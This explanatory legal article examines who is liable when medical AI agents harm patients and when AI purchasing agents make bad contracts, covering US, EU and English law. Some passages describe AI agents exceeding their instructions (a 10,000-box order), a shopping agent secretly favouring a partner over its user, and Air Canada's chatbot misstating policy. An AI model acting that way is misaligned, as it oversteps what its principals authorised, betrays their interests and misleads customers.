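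Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The stronger argument for its safety is that the AI can prescribe only creams and gels, not tablets such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin or fails to improve the acne, so the restriction limits the harm from a bad prescription. It doesn't prevent the harm that could come from delayed treatment if the AI mistakes a skin cancer for acne.

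Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla raises the same federal questions as Doctronic, including whether the product is a device that needs FDA review. That question is especially hard to avoid for Nolla because its software diagnoses a condition from photographs, as IDx-DR does.

### What kind of guarantee Utah had

When Doctronic's trial began, its safety guarantee was mainly a set of fixed limits on what the agent could prescribe and a doctor's approval of each renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could have refused the plan but accepted it, as a regulator would with a safety case. Doctronic reportedly had malpractice insurance, but the signed agreement didn't require it. The Office now requires companies to self-insure or buy insurance before they enrol a patient. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, it also asks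 applicants for their insurance policy, a working demonstration and, for generative AI, a list of the test cases they have used.

That guarantee was reasonable when a doctor approves every renewal, but it didn't cover whether the agent could safely prescribe alone. To guarantee that, the state would also need an upper bound on how often the agent renews a drug that seriously harms someone, and the trial has so far collected mostly agreement rates.

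The Office could start to fill this gap while doctors still approve every renewal. It could arrange kidney tests for 300 randomly chosen patients whose lisinopril renewals were recommended by the agent and approved by the reviewing doctor. If none had failing kidneys, the Office could be 95% confident that the agent and the doctor together miss the problem in no more than about 1% of such renewals. If even a few did, the Office would know that patients need a blood test before the agent renews their lisinopril alone.

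## Who pays when a medical AI system harms a patient?

Suppose the agent renews lisinopril for the woman whose kidneys are failing. Two weeks later, her potassium rises so high that her heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but she has permanent brain damage. A hospital doctor had approved the renewal, and the hospital rents the agent from a developer. In the US she could sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, mostly under state law, which varies.

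She must prove against each defendant that the renewal probably caused the cardiac arrest. The defendants will answer that failing kidneys can raise potassium without any drug. She will need a specialist to testify that stopping lisinopril would more likely than not have prevented the injury. She will also need the records of what the agent asked and recommended, which the developer probably holds.

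### The doctor

To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that the doctor didn't meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same position. She usually needs another doctor to testify to that. Her expert could say that patients on lisinopril need regular kidney and potassium tests, so a reasonable doctor would have looked for a recent result. The doctor could reply that his colleagues approve refills from a queue without looking for one.

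Courts have traditionally given much weight to what other doctors customarily do. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that this may be changing. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that relies less on custom and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where ordinary practice falls short of them. If a state's courts follow it, a guideline on kidney tests could defeat the doctor's reply.

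The doctor made the decision, so he can't escape liability just because the agent recommended the renewal. The KevinMD opinion article *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician signs. Doctors mostly seem to accept this. In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, most thought they would remain responsible when they used AI, although some wanted to share liability if they had followed the instructions.

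Ignoring an AI system can be risky too. Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that a doctor might be negligent for not using AI or careless for relying on it too much. If a patient in the Kenyan trial had been harmed after a clinician ignored one of AI Consult's red alerts, the logged alert would have been strong evidence against the clinician.

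### The hospital

An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a hospital usually pays when a doctor it employs loses a malpractice suit. But many American doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may then avoid liability unless the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it. Software isn't an employee either, so this rule doesn't automatically make the hospital liable for the agent's own mistake.

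The woman can also claim that the hospital itself was careless. Hospitals are supposed to validate AI tools, train staff to use them and audit the results. Her claim would be strong if the hospital's laboratory had a recent test showing kidney failure and nobody had connected the agent to those results. If no test existed, she would have to argue that a reasonable hospital would have required one. Her claim would also be stronger if the hospital had given doctors one minute per renewal.

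This claim often fails for lack of evidence. Most states keep at least some of a hospital's internal quality reviews confidential, so the patient may never see a report that warned about the agent. There is also little agreement yet about how thoroughly a reasonable hospital would test AI.

Bringing a case as a product claim may not lower the burden of proof. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) describes a man whose wife died after a contaminated infusion. Alabama's highest court let him bring product liability and warranty claims against the hospital, but he still had to prove that it breached the standard of care.

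### The developer

In a product liability claim, the woman has to show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings injured her. She doesn't have to find a careless employee. Her best argument is that the design was defective because the developer could have built the agent, at little cost, to refuse lisinopril renewals without a recent kidney test.

First, she may have to persuade the court that the agent is a product at all. Many American courts have reserved product liability for tangible things and treated software as a service or as information. Software inside a device, such as a pacemaker, is less of a problem because the device is plainly a product. For software alone, the law is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as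 a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties later settled. A renewal agent should be an easier case because the woman is complaining about a prescription it sent, not an opinion it expressed.

If the court decides that the agent is not a product, the patient has to prove that the developer was negligent. A developer that tested its agent carefully could win even though the agent made a terrible mistake.

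A failure to warn is a weaker basis for her claim. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor, not the patient. If the developer told the hospital's doctors that the agent couldn't see laboratory results, it may have met that duty.

A decided case shows how blame can shift from the software company to the clinic. In 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic for heart screening because his father had recently died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a company whose software classified each result as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, and according to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

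In the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a patient's widow lost her negligence claim against HeartWise. The clinic was responsible for interpreting the results of HeartWise's screening programme, and her own experts blamed the clinic for using a programme meant for people in their fifties. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she hadn't included that in her complaint. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the result to a licence that left final medical decisions to doctors. This account is incomplete, because the court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising and the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors.

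A patient suing the developer of a renewal agent should therefore challenge the agent's design from the start. She should also keep the developer's advertisements, because if they promised that the agent catches unsafe renewals, she might have a claim even where the contract makes the doctor responsible.

### If no doctor approved the renewal

If the agent had renewed the drug by itself, the woman would have one fewer defendant to sue, and the other two would lose one of their best defences.

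| Defendant | Doctor approved the renewal | Agent acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have asked for a kidney test | Probably not liable if he never saw the request, unless he supervised the agent carelessly |
| Hospital | Liable for an employed doctor's negligence and for its own | Liable only for its own negligence, such as poor testing or monitoring |
| Developer | Can argue that the doctor had the final say | Has no reviewer to blame, but may still blame the patient, the pharmacist or the original prescriber |

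The developer would also find it harder to rely on a warning to doctors. Some courts have required vaccine makers to warn patients directly in mass vaccination campaigns, where no doctor considers each patient individually. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that prescribes without a doctor.

But the woman may have to prove more than she would against a doctor. A doctor who renews a drug carelessly is negligent, but if an agent makes the same mistake, she has to show that the agent was defective or that a company was careless in building or using it. A developer could argue that no agent is perfect and that this one makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Courts could solve this by holding the company liable whenever its agent does something that would be negligent if a doctor did it, but they haven't yet settled on that rule.

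A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would come close. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the bill would license companies to provide medical care through AI, even without human supervision. A company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its service, so the woman would know whom to sue. Before a company could move beyond a provisional licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. However, the bill would cap pain-and-suffering damages against companies in a state trial programme and shield the doctor each company names as medical director from automatic liability. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

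Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer in the woman's case could still argue that lisinopril didn't cause her injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't make developers automatically liable, so she would still have to prove a defect or negligence.

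Some developers accept responsibility voluntarily. The company behind IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, has said that it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic also has insurance, and its Utah agreement leaves patients their usual remedies. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the Utah trial's malpractice coverage for AI decisions may influence later courts, but the law firm considers liability unsettled. An insured company can still deny fault, and its insurer may pay for lawyers to contest the claim.

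Courts have tested these questions in very few cases. In October 2025, Srivastava said that no documented American malpractice case had AI at its centre. Some lawsuits involve medical algorithms in other ways. For example, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off payment for elderly patients' care. In 2025, a federal judge let their contract claims proceed but dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrode them. No reported decision seems to concern an AI agent that prescribed a drug without a doctor's approval.

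### How FDA approval can block a claim

The closest decided case involves an automated insulin pump. Anthony Higginbottom, a minor with diabetes, used a Dexcom glucose sensor with a Tandem pump. According to his father's lawsuit, the sensor wrongly showed high glucose on the morning of 5 August 2020, so he gave himself extra insulin. The pump kept adding insulin, including another dose while he was driving in Wyoming. He passed out, hit a county truck and died.

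In *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc* (2024), Judge Hayes dismissed the father's claims against Dexcom and Tandem but allowed him to amend them. The claims against Tandem failed because he hadn't identified what was wrong with the pump. California also doesn't allow strict liability claims over the design of prescription devices, so he would have had to prove that Tandem was negligent. The claims against Dexcom failed because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides some state-law claims. The court never decided whether the sensor or the pump had malfunctioned.

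Preemption comes from a 1976 law that bars states from adding to federal safety requirements for medical devices or setting different ones. The Supreme Court applied it in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), after a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. As Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* explains, the Court counted negligence and product liability claims as state "requirements". The reasoning is that awarding damages for a bad design in effect tells the manufacturer to use a different one. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's design and granted it premarket approval, so the patient couldn't ask a jury to reject it.

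A patient can still sue through what lawyers call a "narrow gap". The manufacturer must have broken the FDA's rules, for instance by building the device differently from the approved design. Her claim must also rest on an ordinary duty under state law, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and not only on the broken FDA rule.

A recent case about a child's cochlear implant shows how narrow a gap federal preemption leaves for patients' lawsuits. Fluid allegedly got into the implant and short-circuited it, and a replacement only partly worked. Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge recommended dismissing most of the claims in November 2025. The district court adopted almost all of the recommendation, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*. The court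 dismissed the design, manufacturing and warning claims, largely because of preemption, but let three negligence-based claims proceed.

A 510(k) clearance usually doesn't block a patient's claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had found only that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, so it had set no specific design requirement that a jury could contradict. This is also why thousands of patients could sue Philips after its 2021 recall of breathing machines with crumbling foam.

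The law is least clear for new kinds of device that go through De Novo. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this group, which may include many AI devices (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024, *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*). Lower courts look at the "special controls" that the FDA writes for each type of De Novo device. If these are specific enough, they count as federal requirements and can override state law.

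Courts have reached different results even for the same Dexcom sensor. In 2021, a judge in Georgia refused to find preemption early in the case because the FDA hadn't yet published its special controls, which cover things such as accuracy studies and labels. The FDA published them in February 2022. In 2024, Judge Hayes relied on them to dismiss the claims over Anthony Higginbottom's death, even though Higginbottom had died 18 months before they were published.

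The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana reached the same conclusion in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024). Katelyn Dickson, who was pregnant, alleged that the sensor failed to warn her of low glucose before she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour. The court refused to force her into private arbitration, because the terms she accepted in Dexcom's app didn't make clear that they covered injuries from the sensor. But it ruled that federal law overrode her design claim. It gave her another chance to argue that Dexcom should have strengthened its warnings after new evidence emerged, then dismissed that claim too in September. Tauber (2024), a lawyer who writes for a blog on the manufacturers' side, welcomed the results.

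In New York, however, a federal court declined to find preemption for another De Novo device, made by Merz. According to FMG Law, the FDA documents Merz relied on weren't specific enough.

| FDA route | Can a patient usually sue over the design? |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | No, unless the manufacturer also broke the FDA's rules |
| De Novo | It depends on the court and on how specific the special controls are |
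| 510(k) | Yes |
| No FDA review | Yes |

### When a finding of safety costs patients their compensation

Patients injured by the devices that pass the strictest review therefore have the fewest rights. Doctronic's agent has no FDA authorisation, so the company would struggle to use this defence. But suppose the FDA authorised a similar agent through De Novo and required kidney tests for ten named drugs, but not for lisinopril. A court that followed *Dickson* could stop the injured woman from arguing that a safe agent would have required a test for lisinopril too.

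There is a good argument for preemption. A jury sees one badly injured patient, while the FDA can also consider the thousands who benefited from the device. If juries in fifty states could each demand a different design, a manufacturer might withdraw a device that saves lives overall.

But this argument is only as strong as the FDA's evidence, and a trial the size of IDx-DR's is too small to reveal a rare harm. If the FDA decides to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale, courts could shield a developer from lawsuits because of an approval that the FDA considered provisional. The first patients would bear the extra risk and might also lose the right to sue if they were harmed.

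Congress could avoid this by limiting preemption to harms the FDA examined, or by compensating injured patients in another way. For childhood vaccines, it restricted lawsuits against manufacturers but created a fund that pays injured patients without requiring proof of fault. It has not created a comparable fund for medical devices.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is moving in the opposite direction. It updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether downloaded or used online, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

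ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault. A European patient could therefore claim for brain damage caused by a badly designed medical agent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a manufacturer couldn't use it to recover money that its purchasing agent wasted.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Suppose the woman lived in Germany, where a doctor had approved the agent's recommendation. Her claim against the developer could work like this:

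1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her prescription, her blood results and the date of her cardiac arrest.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. It can protect trade secrets and must keep the order proportionate.
3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned.
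4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Dangerously high potassium is a typical result of giving lisinopril to someone with failing kidneys.

If the technology is so complex that she still can't reasonably prove her case, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. That defence could matter for language models, which sometimes fail in ways that no one expected, but it is a weak one for leaving out a kidney test.

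A European certificate doesn't block the claim the way premarket approval can in the US. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's highest court ruled that if devices of one model may share a dangerous defect, each of them can count as defective without proof that it has the defect. This approach would suit software well, since every copy of an agent normally has the same flaw.

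The new directive also gives patients more time to claim for injuries that are slow to appear, such as some kidney damage. Patients normally have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and no more than ten years from when the product went on sale. For slow-appearing injuries, the directive extends the ten years to 25.

Each member state has to write these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, and progress elsewhere has varied. A delay would matter to patients because they normally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until their country acts, courts would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

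The directive doesn't cover claims against a careless doctor or hospital. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so a patient who sues a hospital for using an agent carelessly still depends on national negligence law.

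Some politicians want to try again. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. But Parliament is divided, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member who supports stricter rules argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

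### The American doctors' proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change who pays. Doctors who use AI at all now generally bear the responsibility, an AMA lawyer said in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. On 29 October 2026, the association proposed dividing liability according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be liable for what they design, hospitals for where and how they use it, and doctors for their clinical judgement, as far as they can meaningfully exercise it, according to the summary in Nonalgorithmic.

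Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they don't control how others build and deploy it. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the AMA's proposal targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital or doctor cover the vendor's losses, even when the vendor's software caused the injury.

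The developer, the hospital and the doctor could reasonably share responsibility for the lisinopril renewal. The developer knew that its agent couldn't see kidney tests and could have made the agent require them. The hospital chose the agent and decided how long doctors had for each case. The doctor had the authority to refuse, but he could only meaningfully use it if he had enough time and information. He should still bear a good part of the blame if he had five minutes and could order a blood test, but the hospital should bear most of it if he had one minute and only the agent's summary.

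In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, Bettelheim reports. Its proposal would make hospitals, insurers and others responsible for harmful errors that result when they require doctors to use a particular product.

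The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this outcome. Its proposal is fair to a doctor who couldn't have known that a test was missing. But a broad liability shield could also protect a doctor who approved 50 renewals without reading them, if approving the agent's recommendations counts as using it "as intended". That doctor would then have less reason to check carefully.

Protecting doctors from lawsuits could also leave patients with less money if federal law already protects the developer. Suppose a jury values the woman's injury at $1 million and finds the developer 60% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 10%. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, even if the patient can't sue one of the others. If the FDA's approval blocks her claim against the developer, she could receive $400,000, or $300,000 if a new law also protects the doctor. Requiring the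 developer to carry insurance wouldn't help, because a liability insurer doesn't have to pay a claim that the law has blocked.

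## When does a contract made by an AI agent bind, and who bears the loss from a bad one?

A purchasing agent's bad order costs money but injures nobody, so it leads to a different kind of lawsuit from the lisinopril renewal. The box manufacturer and its supplier will argue about whether they have a contract and, if so, whether the manufacturer can get out of it. Whether the manufacturer can recover its loss from the agent's vendor matters only after those questions are settled.

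### Why software can already make a contract

American law accepted contracts made by machines about 25 years ago. The main source is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or read the terms. According to the drafters' comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Their example is a car maker whose computer automatically orders parts from a supplier's computer.

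The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2011), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes this leaves courts room to decide. New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, but the law firm Proskauer suggests courts there could use E-SIGN to fill the gap.

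Neither UETA nor E-SIGN validates an electronic will, and a health care power of attorney usually falls outside UETA because the patient makes it without a counterparty. E-SIGN also excludes divorce and adoption papers, court documents, and notices of eviction from a home, cancellation of health insurance or recall of a dangerous product. Other laws may still allow electronic versions of these documents. Both Acts clearly cover an ordinary order for boxes.

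### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on her behalf and under her control, and that person consents. Software isn't a person and can't consent, so the law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

This matters most when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. If the manufacturer tells an employee to order 100 boxes and she orders 10,000, the order doesn't automatically bind the manufacturer, because she had no authority to place it. The question of authority doesn't arise for a tool such as a fax machine. If an AI agent is only a tool, its order could bind the manufacturer even where the same order from an employee would not.

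In their comments, UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent stays within its programming. But they also predicted that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. No American court seems to have done so in a reported decision about a contract that a language model made on its own. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI.

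Agency law fits AI agents poorly, though courts could apply it by analogy. A human agent owes her principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and she may have to pay if she breaches these duties. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that software can't fulfil these duties or be deterred by liability, and that it has no single clear principal because trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape its behaviour. Kolt (2026) adds that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

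The duty of loyalty is a practical concern. Proskauer points out that a developer could program a shopping agent to favour a partner's store even when another store is cheaper. The user might then owe money under a contract that served somebody else's interests.

The company that runs the AI agent, however, is a legal person. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a court might treat the company as the customer's legal agent, depending partly on its terms and on how the customer configured the software. The company would then owe the customer a duty of loyalty. Many of these companies would rather call themselves independent contractors.

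### An order for 10,000 boxes

Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to buy 100 boxes at $5 each, and the agent orders 10,000. The manufacturer expected to spend $500, but the order comes to $50,000. The boxes carry the manufacturer's logo, so the supplier can't sell them to anyone else. Five legal rules could decide who bears the loss.

| Rule | What decides the case | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
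| Attribution | Whether the manufacturer was using the agent to place orders | Manufacturer |
| Apparent authority | Whether the manufacturer made the order look authorised | Manufacturer if it did, supplier if it didn't |
| Ratification | Whether the manufacturer knowingly accepted the order afterwards | Manufacturer if it did |
| Mistake | Whether the supplier should have noticed, and who took the risk of an error | Supplier if it should have noticed and the manufacturer hadn't taken the risk |
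| UETA's error rule | Whether a person or the software made the error | Manufacturer, because the software made it |

A court would probably start with attribution. Under UETA, an order counts as a person's act if it came from that person's electronic agent. According to the drafters' comments, electronic agents include a computer that issues purchase orders by itself. The manufacturer chose the agent and connected it to its own account, so the order is the manufacturer's.

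How much the manufacturer then owes depends on how soon it notices. If it cancels before production starts, the supplier can claim its lost profit of $1 a box, or about $10,000. If the boxes are finished, the manufacturer may owe the full $50,000. The supplier can't increase the bill by making more boxes after the manufacturer cancels.

**Apparent authority.** If the court borrows agency law instead, the agent had no actual authority to buy 10,000 boxes, but the manufacturer still owes the money if its own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe the order was authorised. Giving the agent a company account and payment details would be good evidence of that. The supplier would have a much weaker case if the manufacturer had told it that the agent could spend no more than $1,000.

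If the supplier loses on this point, it can't recover its loss from the software, which has no money. A human buyer who wrongly claimed authority to make the contract could normally be made to pay. The supplier could sue the vendor only if the vendor was itself acting as the manufacturer's legal agent or had done something else wrong.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised contract, which means approving it afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the contract then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Suppose the purchasing manager sees the order, decides that extra boxes might be useful and lets the supplier go ahead. The manufacturer can't later accept 2,000 boxes and reject the rest, because ratification covers the whole contract.

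The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. A warehouse worker who signs for a delivery probably hasn't made such a decision. The requirement could also be hard to meet at a company whose agents place thousands of orders a week, since no employee may know what most of the orders say.

In the American Arbitration Association's 2026 paper on agentic commerce, the association's head, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman consider how ratification could bind companies to contracts that their AI agents negotiate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). They also expect disputes about what an agent agreed to, and class actions when the same error recurs in thousands of transactions. In its summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens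 Next?*, the association argues that businesses should build the legal infrastructure themselves instead of waiting for courts to improvise. The association sells arbitration, so it would benefit from some of that infrastructure. But its concern about records is justified, because a supplier can't prove ratification without showing what the manufacturer knew when it approved the order.

**Mistake.** The manufacturer's best chance of escaping is the law of unilateral mistake, which applies when only one side is wrong. Under the test that Stern and Greenwood set out, the manufacturer must show that:

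- it was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract;
- the mistake made the deal materially worse for it;
- it didn't bear the risk of the mistake;
- the supplier knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet. The fourth depends on the supplier's history with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has ordered 100 boxes at a time for two years, an order for 10,000 should prompt the supplier to call, but the same order from a new customer might look normal. The third condition is the most uncertain. Language models are known to make mistakes, so a supplier could argue that a company that lets one place orders unsupervised has accepted the risk. That argument is reasonable for a small error the supplier couldn't see, but weaker if the supplier noticed something was wrong and stayed quiet.

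UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of her own error when she was dealing with another party's electronic agent and it gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The drafters' comments limit this rule to human error and leave errors by an electronic agent mostly to the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood nevertheless read the rule as letting customers reverse mistakes by their own shopping agents, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it similarly. On the drafters' reading, the manufacturer could not use the rule to cancel its AI agent's order for 10,000, though an employee who had mistakenly typed that number on a supplier's website with no confirmation screen might have been able to cancel.

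A separate part of the rule may help if the two companies plan ahead. Suppose they agree to check every order against a monthly forecast. The manufacturer does its part, but the supplier skips the check. If the check would have caught the error, the manufacturer can avoid the order. This rule covers machine errors as well as human ones.

Together, these rules usually leave the loss with the manufacturer unless the supplier had a reason to notice the error. For card payments, however, Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant may end up bearing the loss from a disputed transaction unless it can prove that the customer authorised it, which is harder when an AI agent made the purchase.

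### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The mistake rule assumes that somebody at the supplier could have noticed the strange order. But if the supplier also uses an AI agent, its staff might not see the order until the boxes are finished.

Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program couldn't get enough market data. Quoine's software, which was closing some customers' positions, bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

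Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 should have known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't chosen the fallback price to exploit a mistake, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

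The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed instructions, because its programmer at least chose the rule that set the price. It works poorly for a language model. The developer of the supplier's agent knows nothing about the manufacturer or its usual orders. If only the developer's knowledge counted, the supplier could almost never have reason to know of a mistake, even if its own records showed two years of orders for 100 boxes. Suppliers would then have an incentive to keep people from reviewing incoming orders.

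The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for countries to adopt, took an approach closer to Mance's in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Countries can adopt the Model Law without this exception.

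Under that exception, the manufacturer would have a good argument against its regular supplier but a poor one against a new supplier. This seems fair, because the regular supplier can cheaply program its system to question an order 100 times larger than usual. The manufacturer would still have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the error, which might be difficult if the agent had misread quantities before.

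### European and English law

The EU has no general law on contracts made by AI agents. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts and requires online sellers to give consumers a way to correct typing errors before they order. National law decides most other questions about these contracts.

German law is unusually generous to a party that makes a mistake. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop because the seller's software had changed the price from €2,650 to €245. A party that cancels must normally compensate the other side for what it spent in reliance on the contract, unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. If the same rule applied to the boxes, the manufacturer could cancel even if the supplier had noticed nothing, but it would have to pay for the wasted cardboard and printing.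 It isn't clear that the rule would apply, because the laptop seller had chosen the right price before the software corrupted it, while the purchasing agent chose the wrong quantity itself.

English courts have long accepted contracts made through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver made a contract with a car park by using its automatic entrance. An English court can refuse to enforce a contract if one side knew the other was mistaken about its terms. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound instead of per skin, which made them about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer must have realised the seller's mistake, so it couldn't enforce the deal. English courts haven't settled whose knowledge would count if both sides used AI agents. *Quoine* could influence them but isn't binding.

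### False statements and forbidden websites

A company can also lose money because its AI system says something false to a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to, didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal described as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

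The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not on a contract the chatbot had made. It was a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow its decision. Still, the reasoning would apply easily to a supplier whose AI sales agent wrongly promises that customers can cancel at any time.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether an agent may shop on a website whose owner has forbidden it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that such products weren't welcome in its store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon. Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, says the court reasoned that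 a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's express ban.

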